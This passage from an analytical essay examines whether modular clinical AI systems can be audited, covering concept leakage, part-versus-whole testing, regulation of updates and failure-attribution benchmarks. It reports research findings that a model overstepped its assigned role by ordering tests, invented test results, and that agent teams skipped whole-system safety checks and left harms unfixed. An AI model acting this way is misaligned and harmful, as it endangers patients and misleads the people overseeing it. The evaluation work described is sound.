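- **Tests of the parts carry over to the whole.** Ghawate and Patil say their results support a design in which developers can test and improve each analytical part independently.
- **The records show which part caused a fault.** Dhar, Singh and Manikonda (2026), in *From Siloed Algorithms to Compliance-First Agentic Platforms*, propose a hospital platform built from agents with separate roles. They reject a single large language model as the main design, in part because it mixes reasoning with action and so makes safety and auditing harder to handle.
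- **Developers can replace one part without re-testing everything.** De Fauw and colleagues present something close to this as a key benefit of their two stages.
- **Someone examines the records.** Alu and Oluwadare (2026), in *An auditable and source-verified framework for clinical AI decision support*, expect a clinician or regulator who questions a recommendation to replay the log and see how the system arrived at it.

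The premises are largely independent. A hospital could keep a readable record of every hand-off and never read it, or it could easily replace parts in a system whose hand-offs nobody can follow.

### Whether the hand-offs mean what they appear to mean

In Mrs Hale's case, the phrase "daughter visits daily" passes from the summary to the hours calculator. Anyone who knows the family can read it and see that it is wrong. Because the calculator follows fixed rules, it uses the phrase as a reader would expect. A neural network in its place might use the phrase quite differently.

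Suppose the developer rebuilds the falls score as a concept bottleneck model. The first part outputs the probability that a patient is unsteady, and the second predicts falls from that probability and a few other such probabilities. The second part could predict better with the patient's age, but age isn't one of its inputs. If the developer trains the two parts together, the first may learn to output 0.81 for younger unsteady patients and 0.84 for older ones. The nurse would read both numbers as "probably unsteady", while the second part would use the small difference as a sign of age.

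Researchers call this leakage. A lot of information can leak this way, because a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, while a number between 0 and 1 with three decimal places can take about 1,000 values and so carries up to ten bits.

Anita Mahinpei and colleagues demonstrated leakage in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021). In one test, a model had to classify a handwritten digit as odd or even, and its only two concepts were "this is a 4" and "this is a 5". The researchers left out all the 4s and 5s, so the correct value of both concepts was always "no" and should have been useless. The second part of the model still did better than chance, because the first part's probabilities varied slightly with the shape of the digit. The leak appeared even when the researchers trained the two parts one after the other, so it doesn't depend on training the first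 part to pass extra information to the second.

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), Andrei Margeloiu and colleagues used attribution methods to identify the parts of an image that the concept estimates depended on. Those parts often did not correspond to anything meaningful about the concept. This evidence is weaker than the experiment with digits because attribution methods have problems, as the tests of heatmaps showed.

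Leakage would mislead an auditor in two ways. The list of findings might look like a complete account of the information the second part received when it isn't. Corrections could also have unintended effects. If a nurse changed 0.81 to 1 because she had seen Mrs Hale stumble, she would also alter whatever else the number encoded, and the score might change for a reason unrelated to stumbling.

Researchers have proposed several fixes, such as training the second part on findings that people have recorded, so that it never learns to interpret the first part's decimals. When Koh and colleagues tried this on photographs of birds, the error rate was about 24%, compared with 20% when they trained both parts together. Another fix is to round every finding to yes or no before passing it on, which removes most of the room for extra information but also hides real uncertainty about borderline cases.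 Mahinpei and colleagues found that the obvious remedies did not fully work.

In *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), Marton Havasi, Sonali Parbhoo and Finale Doshi-Velez argued that models leak largely because the list of concepts is incomplete and the first part treats related concepts as separate. Their model passes on only yes-or-no values, predicts each concept in light of the others, and has a few extra unnamed values for whatever the list leaves out. It predicted about as well as models that leaked, and corrections to its concepts worked much better. Nobody can read the unnamed values, but their location is known, so an auditor could switch them off and see how much the output depended on them.

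The tissue map in the eye-scan system is probably less prone to leakage, because the first network learned only to match labels that people had drawn. The written discussion in MAI-DxO, where one language model plays all five doctors, has a different problem. The tests of stated reasoning described earlier showed that a model's text need not reflect what determined its answer, so an auditor who reads that the sceptical doctor raised an objection can't assume that the objection affected the answer.

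Bakumenko and colleagues recommend combining the parts' outputs with a method that people can inspect, such as a weighted vote with published weights. They warn that if a neural network merges the outputs, the whole system becomes hard to understand even when every part is readable.

### What the parts' own tests can miss

Ghawate and Patil tested CareGraph's safety rules on 20 unsafe sentences and 19 safe ones that they had written themselves. The rules caught 19 of the unsafe sentences and flagged none of the safe ones. In a trial run of the whole system on 80 synthetic patients, the rules removed 56 findings or next steps from the outputs for 44 patients. Most of the removed text seems to have been harmless. A rule meant to catch medication changes flagged phrases such as "start date" and "weight change" when they appeared near the name of a medicine. It blocked one patient's whole summary,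 apparently because the summary suggested confirming the dose, frequency and start date of a medicine.

Part of the explanation is that the test was small. Finding no false alarms in 19 safe sentences is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 15%, by the formula used for audit samples. The other part is that the authors wrote the test sentences themselves, and these differed from the language model's sentences.

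Evaluators can also test a hand-off directly. *Applications of Large Language Models in Radiation Oncology* (Ding, Holmes and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for evaluating radiotherapy plans. Separate modules compare the planned doses with earlier plans and with the limits in the protocol, and a language model writes up the results. The written summaries agreed with the modules' outputs 100% of the time. This is good evidence that the language model was not inventing numbers, but it doesn't show that the plan evaluations were right, because a summary that accurately reported a module's mistake would also count as agreement.

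### Seeing which part is at fault

Readable hand-offs can make some faults obvious, such as the mismatch between Mrs Hale's transcript and her summary. Testing is needed to show how often people or software can trace failures this way in more complicated systems, especially those made of language models that respond to one another's text.

Developers say that modular systems have the advantage of tolerating errors in individual parts, but this tolerance makes them harder to audit. Mascagni and colleagues give the example of EndoDigest, which cuts a video of an operation down to its critical moments. A neural network recognises the stages of the operation, and a rule-based part uses them to locate the moment of interest. The reviewers say that the system performs well even when individual parts are imperfect. This helps surgeons, but it also means that a part can get worse without visibly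 changing the final video, so auditors need to check the stage labels as well as the videos.

### Replacing one part: the new scanner

The best evidence for any of the five premises comes from the eye-scan system. Its first network had learned from scans made by one manufacturer's machines, and images from other machines look quite different. When De Fauw and colleagues ran the unchanged system on scans of 116 patients from a second manufacturer's machine, it recommended the wrong referral for 46.6% of the patients. The tissue maps showed that these errors arose because the first network had labelled unfamiliar-looking structures as additional layers of the retina.

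The team then labelled 527 slices by hand, from 152 scans made on the second machine, and retrained the first network with them. They left the second network alone. The results on the new machine were:

| | Patients | Wrong referrals | Error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before retraining the first network | 116 | 54 | 46.6% |
| After retraining the first network | 116 | 4 | 3.4% |

Chance can't explain the fall from 54 errors to four, although with so few errors the true error rate after retraining could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 9%. The second network kept what it had learned from nearly 15,000 scans, so nobody had to collect confirmed diagnoses for thousands of people scanned on the new machine. The fall in errors suggests that the second network was responding to the tissues in the map rather than to peculiarities of the original scanner.

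The experiment supports replacing one part without retraining the others, but it doesn't support skipping the test of the whole system. That test revealed the 46.6% error rate, and the team needed another one to find out whether the repair had worked. A hospital that used the retrained network for both machines would also have to check that it still read the old machine's scans properly. Even so, a test on 116 patients takes much less work than building a new system, which is an advantage of the design.

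The boundary between the parts was also unusually clean, because a tissue map means the same thing whichever machine took the scan. The parts of CareGraph were more dependent on each other. Ghawate and Patil changed the language model's prompt during their run of 80 patients. Under the earliest version, which produced 19 summaries, the model cited facts from the graph 42 times. Under the last, which produced 56, it never cited the graph. The graph loaded correctly for every patient, so a test of the graph alone would not have revealed the problem. The researchers made the changes one after another, not in random order, and the mix of patients also changed, so the prompt may not be the whole explanation.

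Replacing the model in MAI-DxO changes all five simulated doctors at once. Nori and colleagues ran the same panel on models from several companies, and it improved the models' accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points. This shows that the panel doesn't depend on one company's model, but the researchers had to test it with each model to find that out.

### What papers on auditable systems have measured

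Records are useful to an audit only if someone can use them to find errors. Researchers could test this directly by planting known faults in a system and asking two groups of auditors to find them, one with the full records and the other with only the inputs and final outputs. The researchers would compare how many faults each group found, how long it took, and how often it blamed a part that was working properly.

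Recent papers that describe their systems as auditable have measured things other than auditability. *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* (Alu, Oluwadare and colleagues, 2026), in the last row of the table, logged every prediction of two small models and looked for gender bias.

| Paper | Accuracy of the parts | Quality of the records | Data | Who did the checking |
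| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ghawate and Patil (CareGraph) | 82.7% of trends correct; 38 of 39 safety examples correct | Every graph fact traceable to its source row; 97.9% of graph links with complete provenance | Synthetic patients | The authors and their software; a review by doctors is planned |
| Alu and Oluwadare (retrieval from verified sources) | Not yet built | A proposed list of log fields | None | Nobody yet; a study of 50 to 60 clinicians is planned |
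| Dhar and colleagues (hospital platform) | Triage model 82.7% accurate; it found 61.5% of high-risk patients | 85% to 95% coverage of the requirements in seven laws and standards | Synthetic patients for triage; a hospital pilot for workflow | Software, document reviewers and an outside compliance analysis |
| Alu and colleagues (fairness logs) | 75% and 68% accurate | A log entry for each prediction | 1,000 synthetic patients | The authors |

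None of the four tested whether an independent auditor could use the system's records to find an error. Alu and Oluwadare plan a study that would measure clinicians' trust, workload and speed, and how well the citations support the answers. These measures are useful, but trust would not show whether the records help an auditor, because a clinician may trust a system more for keeping a log even if she never reads it.

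Their proposed log stores patient data only as hashes. This protects privacy, but an auditor would also need access to the hospital's own records.

The coverage figures from Dhar and colleagues show how many legal requirements the platform addresses, but not whether its logs hold what an investigator would need. There are also reasons to be cautious about the other results. All three authors are senior staff at Instil-IT, the company behind the platform. Their abstract describes a prototype running on synthetic data, but the results section reports an 18-month deployment in hospitals. They also say the time to order imaging fell by 7%, but a fall from 32 minutes to 19 is 41%. One result is relevant to modular design. A separate agent that checked discharge summaries reduced the rate of errors needing substantial correction by 42%, though the paper doesn't give the number of summaries.

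The simulation by Alu and colleagues comes closest to an audit. They invented 1,000 patients and set the chance of returning to hospital slightly lower for men than for equally ill women. They then trained a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs much as the points table does. Of the patients who were readmitted, the model identified 70.6% of the women and 45.0% of the men. The log recorded how much gender contributed to each prediction. When the researchers switched the recorded gender of 95 patients near the cut-off, 53 of the predictions changed.

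They repeated the exercise with gender effects of different sizes and reported that the audit detected bias every time. Comparing the effect they planted with the one the model learned suggests a problem:

| Effect planted in the data | Effect the model learned | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −0.10 | −0.44 | −0.34 |
| −0.20 | −0.60 | −0.40 |
| −0.30 | −0.73 | −0.43 |
| −0.50 | −0.78 | −0.28 |
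| −0.80 | −1.22 | −0.42 |

The model learned a larger effect than the planted one in all five cases, and by a similar amount each time. A chance imbalance among the invented patients could explain this, particularly if the researchers generated each set from the same random starting point. If so, a set with no planted effect would probably have looked biased too. The study did not include such a set, so it can't be used to estimate how often the audit would raise a false alarm. The logs accurately recorded the weight the model gave to gender, but could not be used to tell whether that weight reflected discrimination, a real difference between men and women, or luck.

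As in the audit of the care-management score, the researchers needed only predictions, outcomes and each patient's group to find the gap, in this case between men and women. The logs helped to explain the gap, more clearly for the logistic regression than for the other model, a random forest that combines the votes of 100 decision trees.

Neither of those models was modular, so whatever the logs contributed came from keeping records, not from dividing the system into parts. The CareGraph study shows the same distinction. Ghawate and Patil gave GPT-5.6 the raw records of 56 synthetic patients in a single prompt and asked for the same kind of summary, with citations. It cited an average of 21.5 pieces of evidence per patient, compared with CareGraph's 14.7, and its citations pointed straight to rows in the record. CareGraph's summaries were shorter and mentioned more of the expected trends,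 though it had received those trends ready-made. More citations don't necessarily mean better ones, but an auditor can trace a sentence back to the patient's record with either system.

All the summaries in CareGraph's 80-patient run carried the same prompt version number, but the software had also stored a hash of each prompt, and the hashes showed that three different prompts had been used. An auditor who relied on the version number would have treated the 79 completed summaries as the output of one system. The hashes let Ghawate and Patil separate the 56 summaries that shared the final prompt and compare only those with the single-prompt version. Any developer could store such hashes, whether or not the system has separate parts.

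## Whether testing the parts is enough

Parts that score well in tests can still produce very different results when combined, so developers cannot rely on those scores alone to judge the whole system. They would save a lot of work if they could, and if they could replace one part without re-testing the rest.

### Five parts that are each 95% accurate

Suppose the discharge tool has five parts (speech recognition, a search of old notes, the summary, the falls score and the hours calculator), and each is right for 95% of patients. If the errors are independent and nothing corrects them, all five parts are right for 0.95⁵ of patients, or about 77%. Other assumptions give other answers:

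| Assumption | Patients with a correct plan |
| --- | --- |
| Errors are independent and nothing corrects them | 77% |
| No two parts fail on the same patient | 75% |
| All five parts fail on the same patients | 95% |
| Errors are independent, and the nurse catches half of the wrong plans | 89% |
| The last four parts are right only 85% of the time on what they really receive | 50% |

Errors are probably correlated to some extent, because a patient who speaks quietly or uses an interpreter may lead several parts to make errors at once. This raises the overall figure, but it also means the same people get the bad plans.

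The last row is the most worrying. A developer may have tested the summary on clean transcripts, but in use it receives whatever the speech software produces on a noisy ward. The 95% figure would then be weak evidence of how well it will do there.

### A system built from the best parts

In *The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems*, Bedi, Mlauzi and colleagues (2025) tested whether a system built from the best parts performs best. They used 2,400 real cases from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Every patient came to the emergency department with acute abdominal pain and had one of four conditions: appendicitis (957 patients), an inflamed gallbladder (648), pancreatitis (538) or diverticulitis, an inflammation of the bowel (257).

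The researchers divided diagnosis into three tasks. Gathering information meant requesting examinations, blood tests and scans, and the system received only the results it requested. Interpreting the blood tests meant labelling each result as high, normal or low. The last task was to produce a ranked list of diagnoses.

The researchers set aside 20 cases for writing prompts. Eight language models each did all three tasks alone on half of the remaining cases, and the researchers chose the best model for each task. GPT-4o gathered information most efficiently, GPT-4.1 labelled the most blood results correctly, and Gemini 2.0 Flash made the most correct diagnoses (78%). The researchers combined these three into a "Best of Breed" system. They then tested this system, the eight single models and 25 other multi-agent systems on the other 1,190 cases.

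| System | Information-gathering efficiency | Blood results labelled correctly | Correct diagnoses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best of Breed | 0.13 | 85.5% | 67.7% |
| Most accurate single model (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | 0.09 | 80.7% | 75.6% |
| Most accurate multi-agent system (Gemini 2.0 Flash for gathering and labelling, GPT-4o for diagnosis) | 0.11 | 82.8% | 77.4% |

Best of Breed, the system built from the best parts, had the highest process scores of the three systems but the least accurate diagnoses. Its accuracy was nearly ten points below the top system's (95% confidence interval 7.1 to 12.4). That comparison is slightly unfair, because the researchers identified the top system by its score on these same cases. But Best of Breed also beat only two of the other 25 multi-agent systems, whose median accuracy was 73.2%.

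Across all 34 systems, information-gathering efficiency had almost no correlation with diagnostic accuracy (Spearman's ρ = −0.057, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and −1 means opposite ones). A hospital that chose a system for its efficiency would have been about as likely to get an accurate one as if it had chosen at random.

### Why the best parts did badly

The efficiency measure is part of the explanation. It divides the share of guideline-recommended checks a system covers by the number of tests it orders, so a system can score well by ordering few tests. Best of Breed covered 46% of the recommended checks with 3.6 tests per patient, while the most accurate system covered 71% with 6.5. The researchers had tried to prevent this by requiring at least 50% coverage when they chose the winners. GPT-4o passed with 64% when working alone, but fell below the minimum once part of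 the combined system.

Bedi and colleagues found that the part that gathered information stopped too early in 7.1% of cases, often without a scan for patients with pancreatitis. This left the part that made the diagnosis with too little information. Gemini tried to order tests itself in 13.9% of cases, which its role did not allow, and it invented test results just as often. The most accurate system invented results in only 0.4% of cases.

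Gemini's 78% score was for both ordering tests and diagnosing patients. The researchers had not measured how well it diagnosed patients from information that another model had chosen. The last row of the arithmetic has the same problem.

The full results include several systems that differ from Best of Breed in only one part:

| Gathers information | Labels blood results | Makes the diagnosis | Correct diagnoses |
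| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67.7% (Best of Breed) |
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet** | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73.2% |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o | **Claude 3.5 Sonnet** | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67.4% |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | **Claude 3.5 Sonnet** | 70.6% |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | **Llama 3.3 70B** | 71.9% |

Replacing the model rated best at gathering information with one rated lower raised accuracy by more than five points. Replacing the model rated best at diagnosis also helped. Gemini had made more correct diagnoses than Claude or Llama when each was tested alone, but it made the fewest of the three when GPT-4o gathered the information. The choice of model for labelling blood results made little difference.

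Bedi and colleagues mainly blame poor compatibility between models from different companies, which may format and interpret information differently. They note that systems with three different models had a median accuracy of 71.2%, against 74.8% for systems in which two parts shared a model. But only six systems had three different models, and GPT-4o gathered the information in four of them. The other two scored 73.2% and 72.8%. All seven multi-agent systems that used GPT-4o to gather information scored below 72%, including the one that used GPT-4o for everything. The failure therefore seems to be due more to GPT-4o requesting too few tests than to mixing companies' models, although Gemini was an especially poor model to pair with others because it tended to invent missing results.

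The study has other limits. The cases came from one hospital, and every patient had one of four conditions, whereas a real emergency department also sees people with kidney stones or with nothing seriously wrong. The parts worked in a fixed order, so the diagnosing part could not send a case back for another scan. Newer models have replaced all those tested and may invent results less often. There is no known replication with 2026 models.

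*ClinicalAgents* (2026) describes a multi-agent clinical system running on GPT-5.2. The system scored 0.511, compared with 0.458 for a simpler pipeline run seven times with a majority vote, and it used about a fifth as much text. So a well-designed division of labour can help, but the experiment did not test whether choosing the best part for each task produces the best system.

In *More Is Not Always Better* (2026), adding components to a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, made its answers to general-knowledge questions worse. On a scale from 0 to 1, the answers averaged 0.233 with tools alone and 0.177 with all five optional components. A larger model might do better with the extra components. *AI Consilium* (2026) cautions that medical studies of multi-agent systems usually change several things at once, so a gain over a single model doesn't show that the interaction between agents caused it.

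### How a change in one part upsets the others

A system that works well when it is new can still go wrong when someone improves one of its parts. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) described this problem from their experience at Google and called it the CACE principle, for "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A model that learns from data adjusts to its inputs, including their faults. If those inputs come from another model, correcting the faults can therefore make the system work less well.

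Suppose one part of the discharge tool estimates the probability that a patient is unsteady, always 0.1 too high. The next part learned from those estimates to warn the nurse when the estimate reaches 0.6. The developer then corrects the estimates. A patient who used to get 0.65 now gets 0.55, so the tool no longer warns the nurse, although the patient is no steadier and the first part is more accurate.

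Improving one model can also make the combined decision less accurate when several models vote. For example, three models might read the same ten scans and decide by majority. Model A misreads scans 1 and 2, model B misreads 3 and 4, and model C misreads 5, 6 and 7. No two models misread the same scan, so the majority is always right. The developer then replaces C with a better model that misreads only scans 1 and 3. Now two models misread each of those scans. The new model is right 80% of the time, up from 70% for C, but the accuracy of the vote falls from 100% to 80%.

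Sculley and colleagues also warn about "undeclared consumers", systems that use a model's output without its developer knowing. For example, a hospital's bed managers might start using the falls score to plan staffing. If the developer changes the score to suit discharge nurses, the staffing plan changes too, and the developer has no reason to test the plan. They suggest restricting who can use an output and keeping a frozen copy of the old version until someone has checked the new one, though maintaining two versions costs money.

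Information can also get lost between parts that are all working properly. Mrs Hale might say that her daughter comes on Sundays when she can get a lift. This becomes "daughter visits on Sundays" in the summary, and then "weekly visitor" in the input to the hours calculator. Each step condenses the one before fairly and would probably pass its own test, but the plan now relies on help that may not come.

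Replacing one part is still possible despite these problems, as the eye-scan system's move to a new scanner showed. But the more loosely developers define what passes between the parts, the less they can count on the replacement working.

### Agent teams that skipped the whole-system test

When language models work as a team, each may finish its own part while none checks the whole. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of agents running on the same model. The tasks were software and consulting work, not care, but one was to build a program that decides from synthetic intensive-care records whether to treat a patient for sepsis.

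The instructions gave two goals: catch at least 95% of sepsis cases, and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 a patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so a program had to treat at least 27 patients to meet the safety goal, at an average cost of at least $1,445. No program could meet both goals, and the experiment measured which one the agents favoured.

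Each team had a manager agent that divided the work and eight coding agents that each wrote one module. With Claude Mythos Preview, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than programs built by a single agent. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. On another task, building a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A developer could not have predicted a team's behaviour from tests of the single agent or from the same team's behaviour on a different task.

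The agents' transcripts help explain the sepsis result. With Mythos Preview, teams ran the finished program on real data less often than single agents did, and so noticed less often that it missed patients. When they did notice, they were less likely to fix the problem. Across models, the single agents' programs scored 24 points higher than the teams'. The difference shrank to about 4 points after the researchers adjusted for whether any agent had tested the whole program, noticed harm and tried to fix it.

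Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, after the social psychology finding that bystanders are less likely to help when others are present. The statistical adjustment can't prove that skipping these steps caused the gap. On the recommender, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

Having agents review one another's modules did not work reliably, with or without instructions to look for safety problems, and neither did giving them a group chat in other runs. In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a safety specification for the whole system, and one coding agent served as safety lead, responsible for the finished program and allowed to change any module. Either measure alone gave uneven results. All the models were versions of Claude, so teams built on other companies' models may behave differently.

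If one supplier provides the speech software, another the summary and a third the falls score, each can truthfully report that its own part passed, even if nobody has tested the parts together. Someone at the hospital needs to be responsible for testing the combination and have the authority to stop its use.

### What regulators require when one part changes

In the United States, a manufacturer that makes a significant change to an authorised medical device usually needs the FDA to review it again. A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer get specific future changes approved in advance. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their impact. A change that follows the plan needs no new submission.

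Under the guidance, testing only the changed part is not enough. An earlier version, from December 2024, recommended that manufacturers plan to test the entire device after each change, and again with all the planned changes together. It also recommended that they consider how one change affects another and compare the updated device with the original as well as with the previous version. Comparing it with the original is a sensible precaution, because five updates that each lower accuracy by one point might all look harmless when compared only with the previous version, even though together they make the device five points less accurate.

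Most makers of AI devices did not use such plans between 2023 and 2025, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. Makers without a plan still have to follow the ordinary rules on changes.

A plan is hard to write if another company controls the part that changes, as with hosted language models. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, with comments due by 19 October, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). One of its questions concerns updates to these outside models, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*. The paper sets no rules, but in it the FDA also suggests retesting a modified device on the capabilities tested before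 its authorisation.

Once the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems start to apply, a system will need a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". A change counts as substantial if it was not foreseen or planned for in the original assessment and either affects the system's compliance with those requirements or alters its intended purpose. A system that keeps learning after its release will not need a new assessment for changes that the provider determined in advance and documented.

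The definition covers one system at a time, which creates a gap. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a European research centre on regulation, illustrates this gap with a hypothetical hospital that uses four AI systems from different suppliers. The first estimates a patient's risk before surgery. The second advises on anaesthesia and the third warns when a patient on the ward is getting worse, and both use the first system's estimate. The fourth helps manage beds and discharges, partly based on the third system's warnings.

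The supplier of the risk estimate then releases a planned update that makes it more accurate for older people. Suppose the update moves an 80-year-old man from high to low risk. The ward system raises fewer alarms for low-risk patients, and its developer tested that setting on people the old version rated low-risk. The man may now deteriorate further before anyone gets a warning. None of the four systems has undergone a substantial modification, so the law would not require a new assessment of any of them, even though the combination has become riskier.

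Even a new assessment might not reveal such a problem. CERRE notes that, under general EU guidance on product rules, a manufacturer need not repeat tests on aspects that a modification does not affect. This avoids unnecessary testing when, for example, a machine gets a new handle, but when models depend on one another's outputs, the manufacturer may not know which aspects a change affects until it has tested the whole system.

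### Combining part tests with whole-system tests

Defenders of modular design can reply that testers can test both the parts and the whole system. Tests of the parts are cheaper and can cover far more examples. The hospital data that Bedi and colleagues used contain 2,400 patients but 138,788 laboratory values, so a tester could look for rare labelling mistakes that would hardly ever show up in the final diagnoses. Tests of the parts also give results sooner, since a hospital has to wait 90 days to learn who fell but can check today whether the summary recorded a patient's sedative.

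Testing the parts also narrows the search for a fault. Bedi and colleagues could tell from the overall accuracy of 67.7% only that something was wrong. Their stage-by-stage analysis pointed to missing tests and invented results, and the systems with a different gathering part support that explanation. A developer who knew this could change the gathering part, or let the diagnosing part ask for another scan, without redesigning the whole system.

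This reply is convincing as long as the whole-system test takes place. Suppose the supplier of the discharge tool wants to replace the language model that writes the summaries. It could first check the new summaries against transcripts from the real speech software, including their mistakes. If the summaries pass, it could run the old and new versions of the whole tool on the same 300 stored conversations and compare the care plans. It should also run the old version twice to see how many plans change by chance.

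A reviewer should then read every plan that changed, not just compare the averages. In the Bedi study, the most accurate system was right in 174 cases that Best of Breed got wrong. The reverse was true in about 58 cases, calculated from the two accuracy figures. A change that improves the average can therefore still harm particular patients, who may share a characteristic such as a condition or a language. The reviewer should also read a random sample of the unchanged plans, since both versions may have made the same mistake.

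The hospital needs stored conversations for this test, so it can't delete every recording at sign-off. If it combines products from several suppliers, as in CERRE's example, it may be the only organisation that can run them all together. Its contracts should therefore require suppliers to announce updates in advance and keep the old version running until the hospital has finished testing.

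## Whether the records of a modular system show where it failed

When a test of the whole system turns up a wrong care plan, someone has to find out which part to repair. Developers of modular systems expect the records to help, because people can read what each part passed to the next. Identifying which part caused a wrong result, and at which step, is called failure attribution. Researchers have mostly studied it in systems of several language models that do web research or fix software, so most of the accuracy figures come from outside medicine.

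### Which step to blame

A run of the system is a series of steps, with one part acting at each. To find the decisive step in a failed run, imagine replacing a wrong step with a correct one and letting the system carry on from there. If the run would then succeed, the wrong step is a candidate. There are often several candidates, and *StepFinder* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the common rule of choosing the earliest:

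t* = min { t : Z(run with step t corrected) = 0 }

Z is 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one. The decisive step is t*, and the responsible part is the one that acted at that step.

This rule gives an odd answer when a later part should have caught the mistake. Suppose the developer adds a checker to Mrs Hale's discharge tool that compares each summary with the transcript:

| Step | Part | What happened | Would correcting this step have saved the plan? |
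| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Speech software | Transcribed "My daughter comes on Sundays" | Nothing to correct |
| 2 | Search of old notes | Retrieved the 2024 assessment, "Daughter visits daily" | Yes, if retrieving such an old note counts as a mistake |
| 3 | Summary model | Wrote "Daughter visits daily" | Yes |
| 4 | Checker | Passed the summary | Yes |
| 5 | Hours calculator | Proposed four hours | Nothing to correct, since it applied its rule properly |
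| 6 | Nurse | Confirmed the plan | Yes |

If the search did nothing wrong, the summary model is at fault under the earliest-error rule. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead attributes the failure to a later part if that part was explicitly responsible for catching the error and missed it, because the run was still recoverable until then. Under this rule, the checker is at fault, or the nurse if hospital policy makes her responsible for checking summaries.

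Developers will prefer the first rule if they want fewer bad summaries and the second if they want a checker that works. But under the second rule, blame tends to fall on the last person to handle the summary, who in this case had six other discharges and spent about a minute on it. The hospital would probably do better to list every step that could have prevented the wrong plan, then decide which ones are worth fixing.

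### How often software finds the right step

Shaokun Zhang and colleagues published the first benchmark for failure attribution, Who&When, in 2025. It contains 184 failed runs, each labelled with a responsible part and a decisive step. The software under test reads the record of a run and has to identify both. According to *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026), the original paper reported that its methods found the right step in 25.5% of runs in one of the benchmark's two sets and 8.8% in the other.

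Incomplete records were part of the problem. Who&When stored what each part wrote but not what it received, and Chen and colleagues judged that developers could not reliably locate the failure from such records in at least 21% of the runs. They built a second benchmark, TraceElephant, from 220 failed runs of three systems. Its records include the inputs and outputs of every step, along with metadata such as each part's instructions and tools and the design of the system. The researchers then withheld some of this from the diagnosing software:

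| What the software could use | Right part | Right step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Outputs and metadata | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs and inputs | 57% | 23% |
| Full records | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Full records and replay | 66.7% | 33.3% |

This is good evidence for storing prompts and retrieved documents as well as outputs. Replay here meant rerunning the system from a suspect step to see whether a change would have prevented the failure. It added three percentage points, or roughly seven runs.

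Even with full records and replay, the software named the wrong step two-thirds of the time. The researchers had also given it the correct answer to the original task, which an auditor may not have. Without that answer, its accuracy with full records fell to 59.1% for identifying the faulty part and 26.1% for the faulty step. An auditor examining Mrs Hale's four hours would also lack the answer, because nobody can look up the correct number of hours.

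Accuracy has improved since. The best results in two October 2026 papers, by Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, and Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Evolve, Which Models Should Follow?*, were:

| Benchmark | Right part | Right step | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who&When (184 runs) | 72.3% | 52.7% | Deng and colleagues |
| TraceElephant (219 runs) | 70.8% | 38.4% | Su and colleagues |
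| Who&When Pro (300 text-only runs; 89 for the part) | 85.4% | 80.3% | Deng and colleagues |

The two TraceElephant figures come from different methods, so a developer using one method would not get both scores. The method that most often found the right step identified the right part in only 47% of runs.

General-purpose models can also do fairly well when they are simply given the record and asked what went wrong. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 correctly named the part at fault in 82% of the longer Who&When runs, and Claude Opus 4.8 correctly named the step at fault in 39%. Judging by the percentages, the test appears to have included only 28 of these runs, so one run changes a score by more than three percentage points.

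Deng and colleagues got their results by working out which earlier steps each step took information from, then following suspicious information through the run. In one example, a web-browsing agent retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12. At step 16 another agent compared it with a second ranking but overlooked *Demon Slayer*, which was tenth in the table. At step 19 the system answered that the rankings had five films in common instead of six. The method traced the error back to step 16, as the human annotator had.

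*Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) likewise reports that accuracy depends on both how the software organises the record and which model reads it. In both studies, software reconstructed the links between steps afterwards. A supplier could instead record some of these links while the tool is running, for example by storing which transcript line or old note each sentence of a summary came from. An auditor would still have to check that the stored links were accurate.

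Software would probably do worse on real failures than the 80.3% for steps in *Who&When Pro*. That paper replayed the beginning of a successful run exactly, then inserted one error. According to *ReCast* (2026), it kept only the runs in which this error turned success into failure. This method produced 12,326 runs with unusually reliable labels. But each failure has a simpler cause than many real ones, where an ambiguous request, an old document and a careless check may all contribute.

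Another limit, noted in *CatchBench* (2026), is that Who&When Pro begins with a run already known to have failed. In Mrs Hale's case, nobody knows yet that the run failed, because her plan looks complete and contains no error message. Even software that could trace every known failure would not help until somebody complained.

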